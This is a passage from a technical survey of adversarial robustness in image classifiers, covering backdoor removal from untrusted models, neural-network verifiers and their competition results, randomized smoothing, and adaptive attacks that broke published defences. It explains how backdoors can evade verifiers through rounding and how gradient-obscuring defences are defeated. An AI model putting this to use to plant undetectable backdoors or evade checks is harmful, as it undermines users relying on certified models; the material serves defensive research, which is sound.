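Step 2 needs the odd formula because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies near its edge. If x′ were chosen uniformly along the line, it would fall in the inner half of the line half the time, whereas a random input falls there with a probability of only 2^−n. With the formula, x and x′ are each uniformly random on their own, although together they lie on a line with x*. Each therefore has at most a 1% chance of getting a corrupted answer, wherever x* is. Querying points close to x* would not work,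 because the attacker could have corrupted the answers at all of them.

For example, let x* be the centre of a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. The correct answer there is 3, but a backdoor makes the model return 50. Suppose h rises by 2 per unit of distance in the chosen direction, and the two random points are at distances 0.990 and 0.997 from x*. The model's answers there are 4.980 and 4.994, so the line has slope 0.014 / 0.007 = 2. Extending it back to the centre gives 4.980 − 0.990 × 2 = 3, without using the corrupted answer of 50.

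This method amplifies small errors. If the two answers were off by 0.0001 in opposite directions, the result would be off by about 0.028, some 280 times as much. In general the error grows by a factor of order n, which is why the model has to be so accurate. A single attempt misses by more than δ at most about 12% of the time. Corrupted answers account for about 2 percentage points of this, and pairs of points that lie too close together account for the rest. By Hoeffding's inequality, the median of 101 attempts misses by more than δ with a probability below 1 in 10^12. This takes 202 queries in any number of dimensions and no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of labelled examples that grows with n.

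The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ. A refined version prevents the attacker from pushing it up or down on average, provided the noise in the true labels is not malicious. It also reduces the growth of errors from about n to about n^0.9, or from 3,072 to roughly 1,400 for the small image, ignoring constants. Another version handles polynomials, but its errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

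For classifiers on bit strings, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues replace the whole model. Any such classifier can be written as a weighted sum of parities, functions that depend only on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. For some simple rules, such as shallow decision trees, every parity in the sum has a weight of at least some τ. An accurate model of such a rule must give each of these parities a weight of at least τ/2, whatever its backdoor does. The defender queries the model using an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin to find all parities with weights that large, then estimates their weights afresh from labelled data. The untrusted model serves only to identify which parities to consider.

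In both cases, the defender is guaranteed essentially the result they would have got from a clean source chosen independently of the attacker. It can still fail on some inputs, as a clean model can, but the attacker hasn't selected them. The defender can check the untrusted model's accuracy on a random sample, but they have to assume that the correct labels follow a rule of the right kind. No method can work for every data distribution, and it is unknown whether photographs have a suitable structure. The results therefore prove that an undetectable backdoor can be removable, but they don't establish a defence for image classifiers.

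### Defendability and learning

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) study a different game, in which the attacker chooses the data distribution and the true rule but not the input. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe it, the rule comes from a known class, and the backdoored model disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees the model's full description and random examples labelled by the model, not by the true rule. The defender must work out what the true rule returns on a randomly chosen input. Roughly, a class of rules is defendable if the defender can do this reliably, and efficiently defendable if the defender can do it in polynomial time.

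If a rule can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently when ε is small and the input comes from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 examples and the model is wrong on one input in a million. The chance that any of the examples has a wrong label is then at most 0.1%. When all the labels are correct, the learner produces a good approximation of the true rule, and since the test input is random, this approximation is probably right on that input too.

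A defender who does this hardly needs the untrusted model except to supply labels. Ideally, the defender could use the model's description to build a defence even where learning from examples is too hard. A central open challenge, according to AISI, is whether any natural class of rules is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. If there were none, this kind of defence would be available only for models that the defender could have learned anyway.

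The assumption that the input is random is also strong. A loan applicant who has bought a trigger doesn't submit a random application, and the linear method above was designed to cover that case.

### Testable sanitization

A 2026 paper that Lange and colleagues describe starts from the seller's claim that a classifier has a small boundary volume, meaning that few inputs lie close to a change of label. In testable sanitization, an efficient algorithm receives the classifier along with samples from the data distribution. It must either reject the classifier or produce a new one that is close to it and has a small boundary volume. It must not reject a classifier for which the claim is true.

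This is compatible with undetectable backdoors. If a backdoored classifier is indistinguishable from a robust one, the algorithm can't reject it noticeably more often than the robust one, because doing so would detect the backdoor. The algorithm therefore has to accept the backdoored classifier and repair it without determining whether it has a backdoor.

The method makes no assumption about the data distribution, a large advantage over the linear one. But for inputs with d values, the repaired classifier is robust only within a radius about √d times smaller than the claimed one. For the 3,072-value image, a claimed radius of 1 shrinks to about 0.018. This loss is unavoidable in this general setting, up to logarithmic factors. A backdoor whose changes are longer than the reduced radius can survive the repair.

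If the data are Gaussian, the learner of Lange and colleagues can be used to avoid this loss. A user draws fresh Gaussian inputs, labels them with the untrusted classifier, and uses the learner to train a replacement on them. The learner's bound on boundary volume applies to the replacement whether or not the original had a backdoor, so changes within the chosen radius can alter the label of only a small share of inputs. If the original is close to a robust classifier, the replacement also makes approximately the same predictions. The replacement may still be wrong on particular triggered inputs, and by the earlier calculation, training it would take more than 10^348 steps for a small image.

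## Proofs of robustness for particular networks

Certifying that a ReLU network is robust at a given input is coNP-complete, so probably no efficient method works for every network. But a user needs proofs only for the network they have and the inputs they care about. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs and now handle many trained networks, though mostly small ones.

### Interval bounds

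The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range each input value can take within the budget and calculates a range for every number the network computes, layer by layer. If the lowest score in the current label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range, no permitted change can flip the label.

For the linear classifier from the introduction, the method is exact. It finds that a score of +0.5 can end up anywhere between −0.42 and 1.42, and an attacker can reach both ends. With more layers, the ranges are usually too wide. Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 that computes

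relu(x) − relu(x).

The output is always 0. Interval bound propagation gives each relu the range [0, 1] and then subtracts the ranges as if the two could vary independently, which gives [−1, 1]. An output of 1 would need x to be 1 in the first relu and at most 0 in the second. This example is artificial, but trained networks have the same problem because many of their neurons depend on the same inputs, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

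Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the input, by enclosing each relu between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

αx ≤ relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2,

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The network's output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 1/2, the x cancels and leaves an upper bound of 1/2. The same argument gives a lower bound of −1/2, so the range is half as wide as before. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which tunes its bounds by gradient ascent. It won that year's competition.

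### Splitting into cases

The remaining error arises because the verifier handles positive and negative x together. If x is at least 0, the output is x − x = 0. If x is at most 0, both relus return 0. Treating the two cases separately gives the exact answer.

Branch and bound applies this idea to whole networks:

1. Compute bounds for every neuron. A relu whose input can't change sign is already linear and needs no splitting.
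2. Stop if the bounds prove robustness, or if a search finds a failing input.
3. Otherwise, pick a relu whose input could have either sign, and start again separately for each sign.

Once the sign of every relu's input is fixed, linear programming can decide the case. The procedure therefore always reaches an answer if it has enough time and makes no rounding errors. But k undecided relus can produce 2^k cases, which for k = 50 is about 10^15. Good bounds can reduce the number of cases to check, because a proof for one case also covers every case that splitting it further would create.

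The computation needed to verify a network depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more undecided relus. On a benchmark of 120 problems that mixes original and rewritten networks, two verifiers settled every problem, while another, NNV, settled 57.

### The 2026 verification competition

The competition runs all verifiers on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Its main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with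 an AI coding tool, came second, solving 3,108.

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
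| Photographs in 200 categories (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

These shares don't measure how robust the networks are, because the people who submit benchmarks choose problems partly for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100, they left out images that a basic method could certify. The result for the largest network is also less impressive than it looks, because it covers only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel.

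Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. That result needs independent confirmation because no other verifier settled more than 123. A false proof would also probably go unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples.

### Which problems finish

The encoded formulas come almost directly from the NP-completeness proof. Each network represents a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers settled all 100 problems, even though 100 variables can take 2^100 combinations of values. This is consistent with the theorem, since random formulas of this size are small for programs that solve 3-SAT.

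Katz and colleagues used the aircraft networks to test Reluplex in 2017. Verification took from seconds to days at the time, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 properties, each within about two minutes.

Many of the problems that verifiers don't finish come from image classifiers of moderate size. One competition benchmark uses six classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to make proofs easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, and those runs alone took about 35 days of computing.

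A timeout doesn't protect a network from attack, because an attacker doesn't need a proof. The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs a gradient search for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN |
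|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaulen's six classifiers (60 problems) | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 (200 problems) | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| SoundnessBench (60 problems) | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |

On the first two benchmarks, gradient search found as many failing inputs as the best verifier did, and the verifier's extra computation went into proving that other images had none. SoundnessBench is different because it contains planted counterexamples that gradient search tends to miss. The standard attack missed them, but α,β-CROWN found 45. Failing inputs can therefore be hard for one method to find without being hard to find in general.

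### Training networks to make proofs easier

Certified training lowers an upper limit on the loss over the whole ball around each training image, whereas ordinary training lowers only the loss on the image itself. The limit is usually computed with interval bounds, so the network learns to keep the intervals narrow as well as to classify correctly. This reduces its accuracy on unaltered images.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that interval bounds currently give the best results despite being so loose. One leading method, MTL-IBP, minimises

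w · (cost limit from interval bounds) + (1 − w) · (cost on an adversarial example found by gradient search).

Raising w makes proofs easier but tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. Earlier papers mostly compared methods at a single setting, so a new method could look better just because its designers had tuned it more carefully. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method automatically and compared the best trade-offs it could reach. They found much less recent progress than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger budgets.

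Another approach limits how fast the scores can change. Suppose the gap between the two highest scores is m, and the gap between the top score and any other can shrink by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance. Then no change shorter than m/L can alter the label. Lipschitz networks have such a limit built into every layer, so computing a certificate takes little more work than an ordinary prediction. The disadvantage is that the limit has to hold everywhere, including in directions that don't matter for a particular image.

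### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a method in 2019 that works with any network, because it needs only the labels the network outputs. It turns the original network into a smoothed classifier. Given an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network gives most often to many copies of x with random noise added. The noise is added independently to each input value and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

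Let p be the probability of the most common label and q that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label everywhere within Euclidean distance

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it. Since q is at most 1 − p, the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and moving x moves the whole cloud by the same distance. The region where the classifier gives the most common label contains a share p of the cloud. For a given p, the region that loses the largest share of the cloud when it moves is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the move. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Until x has moved that far, more than half of the cloud is still inside the region, so the label still wins the vote.

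With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.99, the radius is at least 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Within that radius, an attacker can change every value in a 3,072-value image by 0.021, or about 5 brightness levels out of 256. The noise is typically 24 times as long as this change.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier and not the original network, which may fail on an input much closer to x. Anyone who wants the protection therefore has to use the smoothed classifier, which means running the network many times for each image.

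The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because the user has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose the user picks a label based on a small first batch of noisy copies, and the network then gives that label to all 688 copies in a second batch. If p were below 0.99, a unanimous result would happen less than one time in a thousand, so the user can claim a radius of 1.16 with 99.9% confidence. The confidence level applies to every input, even one an attacker chose, as long as the attacker can't predict the noise.

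Larger radii soon become impractical at the same noise level. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of about 1.9, and a radius of 3 would take about seven billion copies. Adding more noise increases the radius but can erase details that matter. Lange and colleagues point out that smoothing removes the tiny isolated regions where a classifier is fragile, but introduces a lot of error for anything more complicated than a linear classifier. For example, suppose the correct label is "positive" only inside a strip 0.1 wide. With σ = 0.5, even a point in the middle of the strip has only 8% of its noisy copies inside it, so the smoothed classifier answers "negative" everywhere.

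Networks trained on clean photographs also do badly on noisy ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, therefore cleaned up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves on this by preparing the classifier for the differences between cleaned-up and real images. Its ImageNet system combines a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) improves accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs by about two percentage points over Carlini and colleagues' method, but by less at larger radii.

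### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen budget. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand categories.

| Data | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | Certified training | 83.5% | 66.0% |
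| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Certified training | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 Euclidean | Lipschitz network | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 per value | Certified training | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 Euclidean | Smoothing | about 83% | 71% |

The certified-training figures are for Kaulen's classifiers, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. The Lipschitz result dates from 2022. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports a newer design that beats its rivals on nearly every measure, but not this one. The ImageNet figures come from Carlini and colleagues, also in 2022, and later gains have been small.

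ImageNet has the highest certified accuracy in the table partly because its budget is small. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 is just enough to change about 16,000 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness level each. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

Certified accuracy is also only a lower limit on a network's true robust accuracy. Kaulen trained a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on another 14.3% of images, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. For the narrower network in the table, the range is 66.0% to 72.6%. The wider network may well be more robust, despite its lower certified accuracy.

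At 8/255 there is much less doubt, because the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of images. The true robust accuracy of the network in the table is therefore between 35.5% and 36.8%, so a better verifier could add little. Other networks keep 74% accuracy under the best known attacks, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), but nobody has certified that figure. Higher certified accuracy would have to come from certifying networks like those, or from training certifiable networks that are more robust.

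More training data helps to some extent. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. If that trend continued, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as much data. Artificially generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers use exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. A property proved for the exact network may therefore not hold for the network that runs on a computer.

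Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to attack a verifier. They searched for inputs whose distance from a change of label almost exactly equals the perturbation budget, where a tiny rounding error can make the verifier's answer wrong, and found adversarial examples that the verifier had ruled out. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples even within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

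For an honestly trained network, rounding mostly matters when a certificate barely holds, and a small safety margin should usually be enough. Rounding is a more serious problem when the attacker also built the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers planted a backdoor that a verifier missed because it modeled arithmetic differently from how the computer performed it. A user who relies on certificates to guard against a dishonest trainer therefore needs a verifier that accounts for rounding.

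One remedy is interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the true value always lies between them. The calculation has to cover rounding in the network as well as in the verifier. Some verifiers account for rounding in the network, but many that handle larger networks don't.

Rounding also makes competitions between verifiers hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet its limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the counterexample as evidence against another verifier's proof.

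Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They want every claim of robustness to eventually come with a proof that a separate program can check. Marro and Lombardi's result suggests that some of these proofs would be extremely long.

### Do certificates provide security?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, partly because a certificate can cover a wrong label, as with the classifier that labels every picture "panda". Their version of this classifier returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives each input a certificate of radius 0.34.

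An adversarial example can have a certificate too. If an attacker moves an image well past the boundary between two labels, the altered image may be far enough past it to get a certificate for the wrong label. Someone who sees only the altered image and its certificate can't tell that anything is wrong. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend sharing certificates only with trusted people.

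They also warn that a certificate for one distance may give little protection under another. In d dimensions, a Euclidean radius of r guarantees protection against changes to every value only up to r/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the radius of 1.16 therefore covers changes of only 0.003 per value, less than one brightness level.

Defenders of certification can reply that certificates limit the robust risk even if no one can tell attacked images from clean ones. If a network labels the original image correctly and has a certificate there that covers the attacker's whole budget, it also correctly labels every image the attacker can make from it, whether or not the altered image has its own certificate. Under the corrupted-instance definition of failure, a certified accuracy of 66.0% on 10,000 randomly drawn test images therefore limits the robust risk on that distribution to about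 36%, with 99.9% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. This limit holds even if attackers see the certificates, although seeing them may help them attack the remaining images.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection still improves security, but they worry that words like "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other precautions. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which can turn into advertising. It seems plausible for a buyer who hears only that a system is "certified robust", but much less so for one who hears that the certificate covers 66% of test images and changes of at most 2/255 per value.

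## Attack experiments on trained classifiers

A certificate puts a lower limit on a network's robust accuracy, and an attack puts an upper limit on it. Researchers attack every image in a test set and count how many the network still labels correctly, which gives its empirical robust accuracy. For any one network and budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

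A successful attack produces a failing input that anyone can check, and its running time is an upper limit on the time needed to find one. A failed attack gives no lower limit on that time, because someone may soon design a better attack, as happened with many defences.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a more thorough version of the gradient search in the introduction. It follows the gradient of a loss L(x, y) instead of a score. The loss rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y. PGD starts at a random point in the ball around the original image, and at each step it moves every input value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If the predicted label hasn't changed after a fixed number of steps, the attacker can try again from another random point.

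Against a linear classifier, this finds the most damaging change. A deep network's loss can have many local maxima, and the search could get stuck at a poor one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs for each image ended about as far apart as random points in the ball but with nearly the same loss, so for these networks it made little difference which maximum the search found.

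Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and compared an attacker limited to gradients with the polynomial-time attacker of cryptography. Cryptographers, however, limit the attacker's computing time and allow any method. A real attacker can also use queries, averages over many points, or an exact solver.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the matching defence. It looks for weights θ that minimise

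the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ ].

At each training step, PGD attacks the current images, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for PGD on ReLU networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

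Mądry and colleagues found that the attack used in training has to be strong. At large budgets, networks trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method didn't withstand PGD at all. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

The table shows the accuracy of their trained networks against increasingly thorough white-box attacks.

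| Attack | Handwritten digits, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training (40 steps for digits, 7 for CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, most thorough (100 steps from 20 starting points for digits, 20 steps for CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

On the digits, the most thorough attack takes fifty times as many steps as the attack used in training and lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. A single-step attack lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on the same digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

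The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. The public leaderboard RobustBench, which tracks the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved against each network, listed a network from this paper at 44.04% in April 2026. Almost nine years of work on attacks had lowered the network's measured accuracy by less than two points.

### Nine defences from 2018

Most other defences did much worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine papers argued, without proof, that their methods withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on spoiling the gradients that attackers follow. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, each within the budget its designers had chosen. They could not push the accuracy of the other two, which both used adversarial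 training, below the claimed level.

The seven defences spoiled gradients in different ways:

- Some included a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the string as it was, which makes the gradient zero.
- Some made random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient for one random draw was a poor guide to the next.
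- Some put the image through a very long calculation before classifying it, and the gradient shrank to nothing or blew up on its way back.

None of this removed the inputs on which the classifiers failed. When a step had no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but calculated the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step. They averaged gradients over random draws and avoided one of the long calculations by searching over different variables.

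Some of the original papers reported results suggesting that their attacks were too weak. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made for another network. A white-box attacker can also use those examples, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. An attack is also suspect if one step works better than many, if random guessing finds failing inputs that gradient search misses, or if a larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

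Another way to test an attack is to give it an unlimited budget. An attacker who may change every pixel completely can turn any image into any other, so the attack should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this test to networks for machine-read ballot papers. One iterative attack still left a network with 16% accuracy, so the attack must have been failing.

### Thirteen defences from 2020

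An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. In 2017, hardly any papers on defences tried one. By 2020 nearly all of them did, but defences tested this way could still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, most of which had come with adaptive tests. They chose the defences to illustrate a range of ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate of defences in general. However, they made the selection before they knew which attacks would work, and they reported every result.

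The original tests were misleading for several reasons. Many designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others stopped their attacks too early. Some attacks optimised the wrong objective, so more computation would not have helped.

The detector The Odds are Odd shows how attacks can fail by pursuing the wrong goal. It adds noise to an input and rejects the input if the network's scores change in an unusual way. PGD maximizes the loss, which makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label. Attacks that minimize the change to the image stop just past the boundary, where a little noise flips the label back. The detector picks up both, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for a small change that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class.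 After they also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none of their altered images, although it still rejected some ordinary ones.

Another defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately broke the gradients. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so changing the input by less than 0.1% can make the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each one, or two million gradients per image. The designers had used attacks of 20 to 40 steps. The defence may therefore have made attacks need some 50,000 times as much computation, which is about as close as any of these defences came to making failing inputs hard to find. But a computer that calculates 10,000 gradients per second would finish in 200 seconds, and there may be an attack that needs less computation.

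| Defence | Data | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (2018) | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

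Adversarial training alone gives about 50% accuracy under attack at the perturbation budget used for the last two defences, so adding either defence to it made the network less robust. Both networks were trained against attacks that the defence had weakened by breaking the gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences using existing techniques, but no single strategy would have worked against all of them. They therefore concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

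### A claimed defence from 2024

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, makes a prediction from each of several layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, designed to stop any single layer from dominating. The defence had more evidence in its favour than most. It withstood AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks. When an attacker started from a blank image and searched for one the network would classify as a cat, the result had cat-like features, as it does for robust networks.

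Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the released code and improved the attack step by step, at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, searching on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
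| Also averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Much of the apparent robustness came from CrossMax, which made the gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made adversarial examples easier to find, and those examples also fooled the original network. The designers had reported slightly higher accuracy for some larger models, which Zhang and colleagues couldn't test because nobody had released them.

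Zhang and colleagues also ran a positive control on the original attack. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack. It found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the original network were weak evidence that no adversarial examples existed.

Fort found a bug in the first version of this re-evaluation that let changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. The corrected version, whose figures are given above, still breaks the defence. Zhang and colleagues have since saved their altered images and checked them with a separate program, which seems like a sensible minimum for anyone who claims to have broken a defence.

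### The RobustBench record

In April 2026, the best network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 had 73.71% empirical robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The best entries from 2020 and 2023 had empirical robust accuracies of 65.87% and 71.07%. An ordinary network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

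RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every network and lowers its listed robust accuracy if someone finds a stronger attack. The organisers acknowledge that adaptive attacks are valuable, but say they take a lot of time and can't be standardised. They instead restrict entry to networks with useful gradients, no randomness and no internal search, which excludes the main features that made the 2018 defences seem more robust than they were. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading network, appeared to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

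The leading networks all rely on some form of adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this training scales poorly with model size, gives little protection against kinds of change that weren't part of training, and reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design and found that this loss of accuracy remains substantial, except on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, where some robust models matched an ordinary reference network.

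### What more computation buys

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computation could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, over 200 combinations in all. They then fitted formulas such as

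L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss under attack, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments, and two of them, B and E, depend on the quality of the images.

The fit showed that earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for the amount of computation used to train them. With the same computation as the previous record, a network with less than a third of the parameters did about one percentage point better. A larger run on 500 million images produced the 73.71% network, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at around 90% as computation increases. Reaching human performance, also estimated at near 90%, would take about 10^30 operations, or some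 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This estimate extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude from networks of a single type, so it is a rough guide at best, and a better training method could change it.

Part of the gap comes from the way the test defines failure. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered images that the best network got wrong. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the object named by the original label, and some clearly showed something else. A change of 8/255 can apparently turn a small, blurry horse into a different animal. The new answer is then a failure under the corrupted-instance definition, but it might not be under the error-region definition. Without the 727 images, the network's score is 79.49%. The judges were few and knew what they were looking for, so the share of invalid images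 is uncertain. It would also differ for another network, because attacks on less robust networks tend to produce changes that mean nothing to people.

Adversarial training takes far more computation than attacking a single image. With a ten-step attack at each training step, it takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, so training on 500 million images takes as much as 4.5 billion ordinary training steps on single images. With the same amount of computation, an attacker could attack 4.5 million images, spending 1,000 gradient steps on each, if a gradient step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The defender has to train the network only once, and it may serve many users, but an attacker may need to fool it on only one image.

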